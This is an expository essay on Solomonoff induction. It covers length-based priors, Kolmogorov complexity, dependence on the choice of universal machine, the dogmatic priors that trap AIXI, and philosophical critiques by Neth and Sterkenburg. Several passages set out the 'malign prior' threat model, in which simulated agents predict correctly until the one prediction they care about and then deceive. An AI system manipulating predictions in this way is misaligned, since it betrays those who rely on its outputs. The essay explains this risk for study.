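# Malign priors: how judging hypotheses by description length can go wrong

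## How a length-based prior turns programs into predictions

Induction is reasoning from past observations to future ones, such as using weather records to judge the chance of rain tomorrow. A *length-based prior* is a formal method of induction that gives a hypothesis a higher starting probability the fewer bits it takes to write down. The ideal form, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, has very strong guarantees of accuracy. But some people suspect that agents who exist only inside some of the hypotheses could manipulate the predictions for their own ends, a concern known as the *malign prior* argument.

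### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The method is a form of Bayesian inference, which uses three probabilities. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before any data arrive. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all hypotheses so that the posteriors sum to 1.

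Suppose a bag holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The priors are 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "two-headed". The probability of three heads is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.1125 and 0.1. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.2125, gives posteriors of about 0.53 for "fair" and 0.47 for "two-headed".

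The chance of a fourth head is then 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 1, or about 0.74. We can get the same result without the posteriors by averaging over both hypotheses, with the priors as weights. This gives a probability of 0.15625 for four heads in a row and the 0.2125 already found for three, and 0.15625 / 0.2125 is about 0.74. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such an averaged probability a Bayes mixture, and they stress that a predictor can do well with it without deciding which hypothesis is true.

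In this example, the count of coins supplies the prior. Most questions have no such count, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify where the prior should come from. Rathmanner and Hutter describe several problems with an old answer, which is to give every hypothesis the same probability. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, that probability must be zero. The resulting prior also depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. For 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls, giving equal probability to each possible number of black balls produces a roughly flat prior over the urn's proportions, whereas giving equal probability to each of the 2^1000 possible sequences of draws concentrates nearly all the probability around one half.

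Solomonoff's alternative combines two maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and William of Ockham is remembered for the advice to prefer the simplest. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) explain in *Algorithmic probability* that a prior can respect both if it gives every hypothesis some probability and simpler ones more. Such a prior still needs a definition of "simpler".

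### Hypotheses as programs

Code the observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and let a hypothesis be a program that outputs such a sequence. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program; the usual theoretical model is a universal Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A program is itself a string of bits, and its *description length* is the number of bits in it. (All lengths here are relative to one fixed universal machine, and another machine would assign other lengths.)

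This notion of a hypothesis is broad. A program can print a fixed list of last year's temperatures and then zeros forever, or it can simulate an atmosphere and report the readings of one thermometer. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this class of hypotheses covers essentially everything science deals with, because every known physical system follows precise rules that a machine could carry out if it also had a source of random bits for quantum mechanics.

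The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A row of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A thousand digits from a fair lottery almost certainly have high complexity, meaning that no program that prints them is much shorter than one that simply contains them. Most strings are similarly incompressible, because there are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can therefore have a description that saves more than 10 bits. Since strings with short programs are rare, favouring them in a prior is a substantive assumption about the world.

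### Why a program must mark its own end

The natural way to favour short programs is to halve the weight with every added bit, so that a program of length n has weight 2^(−n). But if every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity and so could not be probabilities. The two strings of length 1 have a total weight of 1, as do the four strings of length 2, and so on for every length.

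The remedy is to require programs to be *self-delimiting*. The machine reads its input from left to right, never backs up, and must determine from the bits already read whether the program is complete, so no program can be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1.

The general rule is Kraft's inequality, which coin tosses can explain. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the machine's input, the chance that the input begins with a particular program of length n is 2^(−n). If no program is the opening part of another, the input can begin with at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1.

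### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior gives a probability to every finite string x, namely the chance that a universal machine produces an output beginning with x when its input comes from coin flips:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The programs in the sum need not halt, and many print forever. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) restricts the sum to minimal programs, which would no longer output x if any bits were removed from the end. This avoids counting the same program repeatedly with useless bits appended. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality applies here too.

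Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs from indifference instead of assuming it. Suppose every input of exactly L bits, for some large L, gets the same weight, 2^(−L). A program of n bits runs the same way whatever bits follow it, so 2^(L−n) of these inputs run that program, and their total weight is 2^(−n). Shorter programs therefore get more weight, even though all inputs are weighted equally. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a version in which the hypotheses output probabilities instead of definite bits, and each hypothesis has weight 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

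Given the data x so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end. The denominator is the total weight of the programs that have matched the data, and the numerator is the weight of those that print a 1 next. This is the same shortcut as in the coin example, but the likelihoods are simpler because each program prints definite bits, so it either matches the data or is permanently ruled out. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than 1. Rescaling fixes this but has some theoretical drawbacks.

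*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) bases the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output it. According to its abstract, the paper contains few rigorous results. The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates the basic ideas to a report of November 1960, about when Andrey Kolmogorov began lecturing on description complexity in Moscow. Solomonoff had introduced what is now called Kolmogorov complexity only as an auxiliary concept for obtaining his prior. Leonid Levin later made the theory rigorous, and Marcus Hutter extended the results from predictions to decisions.

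### Four programs and one string

Suppose the data so far is 0101, and only four programs produce output that begins with 0101. The program lengths are invented for this example.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 for ever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0101 0101 0101… |
| B: print 0101, then only 1s | 7 bits | 2/256 | 0101 1111 1111… |
| C: print 010101, then only 0s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0101 0100 0000… |
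| D: repeat 01011 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0101 1010 1101… |

The total weight, M(0101), is 12/256. Programs A and C print a 0 next, and their weights sum to 9/256, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 9/12, or 75 percent. Programs B and D supply the other 25 percent.

If the next bit is a 1, A and C are ruled out. B then outweighs D by two to one, so the chance that another 1 follows is 2/3. If the next bit is a 0, A and C remain, with weights of eight to one. They agree on the sixth and seventh bits, but at the eighth A prints a 1 and C prints a 0. Observations can't change the odds between hypotheses that have made the same predictions, so until the eighth bit the ratio of A to C stays at eight to one, as set by their lengths.

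### How much error the prior allows

The standard measure of error for such predictions is *log loss*. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that then appears, the loss at that step is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 0 bits when q = 1, 1 bit when q = 1/2, and 2 bits when q = 1/4.

Suppose the data come from a deterministic process that some program reproduces, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the whole endless sequence. Then the Solomonoff prior's total log loss, over all time, is at most K bits. The probability it gives each new bit is M of the string including that bit, divided by M of the string before it. When these probabilities are multiplied for the first n bits, everything cancels except M(x₁…xₙ), so the total loss after n bits is −log₂ M(x₁…xₙ). The shortest program's output always matches the data, so M(x₁…xₙ) is at least 2^(−K) however large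 n becomes, and the total loss is therefore at most K.

The toy example can serve as a check if we assume that A is the truth and that every program outside the table has failed by the fourth bit. The loss over the first four bits is 4.415 bits, because M(0101) = 12/256. The fifth bit, a 0 with probability 9/12, adds 0.415. The sixth and seventh add nothing, and the eighth, a 1 with probability 8/9, adds 0.170. The total is 5 bits, the length of A, and later bits add no loss.

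A bound on log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses. A predictor that always guesses the likelier bit is wrong only when it gave the actual bit a probability of one half or less, and each such mistake adds at least 1 bit of log loss. If the total loss is at most K bits, there can be at most K wrong guesses, even in an endless sequence. The limit is only 100 for a process with a 100-bit program, but about eight million for one whose shortest program fills a megabyte, and the bound can't be used to predict when the mistakes will occur.

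Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a more general form of the result. The probabilities that any Bayes mixture assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true sequence. With w = 2^(−K), this bound is about 0.69 K. Length affects the bound only by setting w, so any other prior that gave the true sequence the same weight would have the same bound.

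### When the source is random

Log loss has no fixed ceiling when the data involve chance. Even a predictor who knows that a coin is fair loses 1 bit on every toss. The useful question is how close the predictions come to the true probabilities, and Solomonoff answered it in 1978 for every source μ whose probabilities some program can compute. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the gap between the predicted and the true probability of a 0, square it, and average over the sequences that the source might produce. Hutter and colleagues give the result as follows:

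the sum of these expected squared gaps, over all steps, is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2.

Rathmanner and Hutter state a bound of K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, which is twice as large because it counts the gap for each symbol, not just for 0.

The argument is similar to the one for the deterministic case. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true source gives to x. So the expected log loss of the prior exceeds that of the true source by at most about K(μ) bits. Every gap between the predicted and true probabilities adds to this excess, which limits how many large gaps there can be. For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most about 35. Ignoring constants, the prediction is therefore off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 3,500 steps on average, even if the sequence runs for billions.

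These results depend on using all the matching programs. The shortest one usually contributes most of the weight, so predicting with it alone would save effort. Hutter found that this shortcut eventually works for deterministic computable sequences, though parts of the convergence can be slow. With random sources, its predictions may never converge. Two priors can give nearly the same weight to every string and still disagree about what comes next, because predictions are ratios of weights, and small differences in the weights can change those ratios a lot.

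The full prior has oddities too. Suppose the data are n ones in a row. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability of a 0 on the next step is then 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability shrinks unevenly as n grows. A 0 is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "print a million ones, then a zero" makes a shorter program than the same instruction with an arbitrary number in it. They defend this as a reasonable wariness about simple numbers, and they point out that the total bound keeps such peaks small and rare. Even so, the prior always gives some weight to programs that have been right every time and are about to depart from the pattern.

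### What nobody can compute

No procedure calculates M(x) exactly. Adding up the weights would require knowing which programs ever output x. Because of Alan Turing's halting problem, there is no general method for finding out whether a program that has run for a long time without printing anything will print something later.

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, giving each more and more time, and adding a program's weight to the total once its output begins with x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), but no one can tell at any stage how far it still has to rise. Kolmogorov complexity, as Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, can be approached from above by finding ever shorter programs, again without knowing when the search is over. Predictions are even harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two rising totals, so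 the estimate can move in either direction as slower programs produce their output.

The definition of the Solomonoff prior doesn't include running time, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe to print its next bit gets the same weight as a fast one of the same length. Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, which makes the complexity measure computable. The Solomonoff prior remains an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Solomonoff said, in a line that Hutter quotes, that it could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems".

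Because the prior depends only on a program's length, a short program may hold a large share of the weight even if it computes an entire world in which goal-directed beings arise and gain control over the program's output. The worry is that these beings would predict correctly for as long as it suited them, so that their program was not ruled out, and then answer falsely on the one prediction they cared about.

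## How the choice of language decides which hypothesis counts as short

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In the example of the string 0101, program A (repeat 01 forever) had 5 bits, program B (0101, then only 1s) had 7, and the next bit was a 0 with probability 75 percent. Another universal machine could have a 7-bit code for A and a 5-bit code for B. With C and D unchanged, the probability of a 0 would then be 25 percent. A and B fit the four observed bits equally well, and each machine can compute everything the other can, so neither the data nor the theory of computation favours either machine.

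The difference can be far larger. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. The machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so the probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine that prints s when given the one-bit program 0. If the input starts with 1, the second machine removes the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, because it can run every program of the ordinary machine with one extra bit in front. But it gives s a probability of more than one half.

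### The invariance theorem

The standard defence of description length is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. The constant depends on U and V but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter. Since V is universal, it has a program that interprets U's programs. Running this interpreter followed by U's shortest program for x makes V output x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the opposite bound, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

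A constant of 200 bits is only 25 bytes, less than a line of ordinary code, but it can change prior odds enormously. Suppose one hypothesis takes 300 bits on U and a rival takes 350. The odds are then 2^50 to 1 (about 10^15 to 1) in favour of the first. If the first takes 500 bits on V and the rival still takes 350, the odds are 2^150 to 1 (about 10^45 to 1) in favour of the rival. Changing the machine has shifted the odds toward the rival by a factor of 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If the rival also became 200 bits shorter on V, the factor would be 2^400.

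Evidence can undo this quickly. An observation that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other shifts the odds by one bit, so 200 such observations cancel a factor of 2^200. Theorists therefore often ignore the constant when the data run to millions of bits. Müller objects that work in artificial intelligence and physics often involves short strings, for which the constant may matter more than anything else. Even a long run of data can't separate hypotheses that have made identical predictions so far, such as A and B above. Which one dominates the next prediction then depends only on the choice of machine.

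### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an older form of the problem in 1955. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it, or blue and nobody has observed it yet. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies it will be blue.

It is tempting to answer that "green" is simpler, because the definition of "grue" has to mention observation. Goodman's reply was that this depends on which words the language treats as basic. Let *bleen* be the counterpart of grue, for things that are blue and already observed or green and not yet observed. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word:

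| Hypothesis | With "green" and "blue" as basic words | With "grue" and "bleen" as basic words |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green | grue if already observed, otherwise bleen |
| All emeralds are grue | green if already observed, otherwise blue | grue |

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the argument to programs. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, whereas printing ten zeros and then only ones takes a counter and several more lines. In a language whose basic print command produced a 0 the first ten times and a 1 every time after, the short loop would print ten zeros followed by ones, and a program for endless zeros would need the extra lines. Neth calls such machines "gruesome". He argues that unless we have a principled reason to reject them, the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to expect another zero after the first ten.

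Rathmanner and Hutter offer a practical test for rigged languages, which is to compile programs into a processor's own basic instructions. Suppose someone designs a language in which the command "print j" outputs a long, complicated string. The compiled command has to contain the whole string, so it is no longer short. The test fails if an engineer builds the string into the processor itself, and Rathmanner and Hutter can only say that this would clearly be an unnatural design.

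### A shortcut through another language

Even someone who designs the language may not get the short programs they had in mind. Mark Xu illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with an invented language called python^10. It deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks that doesn't appear ten times in a row, reduces each run of ten to a single character, and passes the result to ordinary Python. Typing the command "print" therefore takes fifty letters.

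But Python has a command, exec, that takes text in quotation marks and runs it as a program. The programmer can write exec once, in forty letters, and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 66 characters instead of 67. For a program with 1,000 letters and digits outside quotation marks, the direct version needs 10,000 characters for them, and the exec version needs about 1,044. The shortest python^10 program for almost any task is thus an ordinary Python program inside an exec command. Xu adds that if exec didn't exist, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for some other language first.

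Xu's lesson is that the detour can lose a language's useful properties. If python^10 had some security property that Python lacks, the shortest programs wouldn't have it, because they would all use exec. Similarly, someone might choose a universal machine on which undesirable hypotheses are long when written directly. But the machine can still run an interpreter for a language in which such a hypothesis is short, and this adds at most the length of the interpreter. The shortest program for the data may therefore be an undesirable hypothesis run through an interpreter.

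Xu applies this to predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, or the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, which would be the counterpart of exec. The python^10 example shows that a hypothesis can still be reached indirectly when the direct route is banned. It doesn't show that the program simulating a different universe is the shortest, because Xu built python^10 to be clumsy, and in ordinary Python a call to exec usually just makes a program longer.

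### When the predictor also acts

The choice of machine does more damage when an agent acts on its predictions and its actions determine what data it receives. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to decisions with an idealised agent called *AIXI*. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs for environments that respond to its actions, and it chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior, discounting distant rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a badly chosen machine can ruin this agent permanently.

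Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts from any rule of conduct that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations exactly for as long as the agent obeys the rule. After the first disobedience, the environment pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The prior still qualifies as universal because every environment has some weight.

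Suppose ε = 0.01 and the value of a future ranges from 0 to 1. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it observes, so the punishing environment keeps 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture however long the agent lives. Disobedience is worth nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Obedience is therefore the better choice whenever its expected value is above 0.01. As long as that holds, the agent never disobeys and never discovers that the punishing environment isn't real.

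In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A rule that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit, which is enough to keep the agent following it, although random guessing would average 1/2. In another example, an agent choosing among slot machines can stay forever with any machine that pays something. The trap depends on the agent caring about the future. An agent that values only the next reward predicts sequences well on any universal machine, because the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices.

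For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*. Their machine scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before the environment receives it. Rewards then don't depend on the actions, so every course of action looks equally good. The machine is conspicuously odd because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic construction to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes disobedience.

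These results undermine earlier claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. One such claim rests on *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another machine. Any computable rule, even "do nothing", can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a test that uses a suitably chosen machine.

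Another claim is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every agent. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is always an environment that rewards the first agent forever for its choice and punishes the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

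Adding exploration can help. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine is used, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of optimality by entering a trap where all actions are equally bad, since anything it does there is optimal.

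### Why prediction alone is safer

A pure predictor can't avoid evidence in this way, because the next bit arrives whatever it predicted. The invariance theorem limits the damage from a bad choice of machine. If a process has a shortest program of K bits on U, it has one of at most K + c bits on V, so V's total log loss is at most K + c. With c = 200, using the wrong machine adds at most 200 bits to the bound, even over an endless sequence. A similar guarantee holds for the actions AIXI takes, and it learns to predict their value correctly, so its lasting errors are about the actions it never takes.

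The guarantee is weak for short sequences. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound allows an error on every one of the first m predictions. The bound also counts every error equally, whatever its consequences. A limit of K + 200 therefore allows a wrong answer even when an important decision depends on it, and agents inside a hypothesis might exploit the choice of machine to get that answer accepted.

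### Neth's dilemma

A more ambitious defense of the Solomonoff prior against the charge of arbitrariness is that the predictions of all its versions eventually converge. Any two versions differ by at most a constant factor on every string, so they assign probability zero to the same events. Under that condition, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. This may fail for some sequences, but both priors assign probability zero to the set of those sequences.

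A separate objection is that nobody can compute the prior. The usual reply is that computable approximations exist, for instance by limiting the time spent searching for short programs. Neth accepts both replies for the sake of argument but denies that anyone can use them together.

His reason is a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any predictor that computes its probabilities in finite time. Start a sequence with a 0, compute the probability the predictor gives to a 1 coming next, and write a 1 if that probability is below one half and a 0 otherwise. Repeat this forever. The predictor never gives the next bit in the sequence a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step after the first, and its total loss grows without limit. The sequence is computable, since this procedure generates it, so the full Solomonoff prior would have a finite total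 loss on it.

Every computable approximation therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence can differ between approximations. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability zero to the sequence of endless zeros. Another computable predictor can give that sequence probability one from the start. The convergence theorem does not apply to these two predictors because they give probability zero to different events. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

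So a defender can keep guaranteed convergence and accept that the prior is uncomputable, or use an approximation and lose the guarantee. In the second case, the difference between a natural and a gruesome machine might persist however much data comes in. Even a defender who had found the ideal machine would have to choose how to approximate the prior.

Neth considers several ways out. One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. All of them would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is a substantive assumption about the world, whereas the prior was supposed to assume only computability. One could also say that the uncomputable prior represents one's real beliefs and that the approximation is just a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical being or a machine can hold uncomputable beliefs. Bayesians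 who regard every prior as a personal judgment can accept the whole argument, because they never expected convergence without shared assumptions.

The 2026 paper *Realism about the external world* counts only results that hold for every universal machine as predictions of the theory. This removes the arbitrariness of choosing a machine, but it severely weakens the theory. After any finite run of green emeralds, some universal machine favours blue for the next one, so the theory can't predict green.

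Neth's argument shows that agreement between approximations isn't guaranteed, but not that two sensible approximations would disagree in practice. Putnam's sequence is also a special case, because producing it means running the predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Neth also grants his opponents more than he needs to, since even for the uncomputable priors, convergence in the long run is no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after seeing a finite number of them.

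### The search for a natural machine

All these difficulties would shrink if there were a good reason to prefer one machine, or a small family of similar ones. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. A machine with a long, arbitrary string built into it would fail this test, because its interpreter would have to contain the string. They admit that the proposal is circular, since people would first have to agree on a natural reference machine. They also point out that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for programs, and think it may be easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is.

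Requiring interpreters to be short may not exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that 7 bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one when ε = 0.01. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the rule of conduct and ε. That could be a small number for a rule as simple as "do nothing".

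Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. In his million-bit example, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, so that it keeps turning into other universal machines, and asked what share of the time each machine would appear in the long run. Those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all machines.

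No such long-run shares exist when all machines are included. Müller constructed an endless series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the process can keep moving along the series and never return. Long-run shares do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose strings describe the state of a gas in a box. One code might list the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might do the reverse. Changing the code only renames the states, so a method that favours no machine should give a string and its renamed version the same probability. But renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, and they can all have the same probability only if that probability is zero. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the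 dependence on a machine will meet this obstacle.

Wei Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether complexity is simply subjective. In a reply, one commenter guesses that any representation of Turing machines that looks simple is within a few thousand bits of the "right" one, but also points out that nothing forbids a machine whose code for NAND, one of the most basic logical operations, is a gigabyte long. Languages also fall into infinitely many groups whose members have short interpreters for one another, and picking a group is as arbitrary as picking a language. Even if the guess of a few thousand bits is right, a difference of 2,000 bits can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2^2,000, or about 10^602.

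## What description length leaves out when hypotheses are compared

Even if everyone agreed on one universal machine, so that every hypothesis had a definite length, people could still disagree about how much length should count. A physicist who tries the shorter of two equations first is using length as a heuristic, and can abandon that equation for other reasons. Under the Solomonoff prior, a program's length is the only thing besides the data that affects its weight. The usual arguments for length support using it as a heuristic much better than they support using it as the sole criterion.

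### The case for length

Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1 percent or more, and at most a million can have one in a million or more. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length. So for any threshold above zero, there is a length beyond which every program's probability falls below it, which means that nobody can keep assigning higher probabilities to longer programs indefinitely.

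Another argument is that code lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. A self-delimiting program of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n). Conversely, given any list of probabilities that sum to 1, one can build a self-delimiting code that gives shorter codes to more probable hypotheses, with 3 bits for a hypothesis of probability 1/8 and 10 bits for one of probability 1/1,024.

The accuracy guarantee seems to be the strongest argument, because it is tightest for sources with short programs. The known laws of physics can be written down briefly, which suggests that the real world is such a source.

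Probabilities must also fall off along a list of hypotheses in alphabetical order or order of discovery, so this requirement gives little reason to favour short hypotheses in particular. It also applies only to the far end of the list. In the example of the string 0101, someone could give the 8-bit program D ten times the weight of the 5-bit program A and leave the other relative weights alone. The probability that the next bit is 0 would then be about 10 percent instead of 75 percent. A prior could also favour longer programs up to a billion bits and decline only after that, and every theory anyone ever writes down might be shorter than a billion bits.

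The link between codes and probabilities holds for every distribution, including unreasonable ones. Someone who is 50 percent sure that a ghost moves the furniture can build a code in which the ghost hypothesis takes 1 bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that "compressible" is relative to a code just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. People can use the link to translate a choice of code into a choice of prior, but it gives them no reason to choose that code or that prior.

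### What the accuracy guarantee rewards

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, claim to show that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for predictors like Solomonoff's. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). Solomonoff's predictors, one for each universal machine, assign a higher probability to the next bit that makes the whole sequence more compressible. They are also reliable, in that their predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

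The reliability result requires the source of the data to be *effective*, meaning that some program can approximate its probabilities from below, as is possible for the Solomonoff prior's M(x). Sterkenburg argues that the supposed preference for simplicity amounts only to effectiveness.

Sterkenburg's evidence is a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They proved that the predictors obtained by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly the Bayes mixtures that give some weight to every effective source and none to anything else, with weights that are themselves effective. Preferring short programs as Solomonoff does is therefore the same as giving weight to every effective source. Sterkenburg concludes that "We got out what we put in", because the argument then shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

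The reliability of a Bayes mixture's predictions doesn't depend on description length, because the bound on its extra log loss depends only on the prior weight of the true source. If that weight is 1/1,024, the expected extra log loss is at most 10 bits, whether the source's program is 10 bits long or 10,000.

Sterkenburg adds in a 2026 chapter that the coin needn't be fair. If a coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, an input of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12 percent and an input of twenty 0s has a probability of 10^(−20). The two inputs are equally long, so length no longer determines weight. Yet all suitable universal machines together produce the same collection of predictors with this coin as with a fair one.

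The guarantee is still tighter for sources with short programs, but this makes it looser for others. At most 1,024 sources can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, so every other source must have a bound looser than 10 bits. Favouring short programs assumes that the world probably has one. That assumption may be sensible, and the success of short physical laws is some evidence for it, but the guarantee doesn't justify it.

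### The reply from the best available method

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper ends with a more promising defence, which relies on a limit of predictors rather than an assumption about the world. People and machines can only use methods they can calculate. If every such method is effective in the sense used in computability theory, the Solomonoff prior is a mixture of all of them, and its total log loss exceeds that of any rival by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the rival's weight in the mixture. A rival with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore get at most 10 bits ahead on any sequence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly in the 1930s. He accepted that nobody could prove it would succeed, but argued that it would if any method could.

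In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that this defence fails as well. The mixture can't be the best available method unless it is available. The probabilities that the Solomonoff prior gives to whole strings are effective, but Leike and Hutter proved that its predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities, aren't. Counting a method as available if its estimates eventually settle on the right prediction doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's construction then rules out a best method in the wider class, and the same happens at every further level.

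Even if the defence had worked, it would have supported giving every method some weight, not giving short ones more. It also offers little guidance on how to approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior for some universal machine and some limit on computing time. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every real learning method makes restrictive assumptions, and to examine them.

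### Simple classes of hypotheses

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) does find a justification for a different kind of simplicity in machine learning, the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses. He measures it by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg 2026), a sequel with the same main title, gives the example of a program that has to identify sea bass in pictures from an underwater camera, using the object's size and the picture's brightness. These two values make each picture a point in a square. One class of hypotheses consists of straight lines with the sea bass on one side. Lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension of this class is 3. The class of all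 polynomial curves can divide any number of points in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

With a large enough sample, the error of every line on the sample is very probably close to its error on new pictures. This holds whatever the true relation between the pictures and the fish, as long as all the pictures are drawn independently from the same source. The class of all polynomial curves has no such guarantee, because some curve will fit any finite sample perfectly and may still fail on the next picture. This gives us a reason to prefer simple classes without assuming that the truth is simple. The sequel extends this reasoning to a choice among several classes, where a learner has to accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler class.

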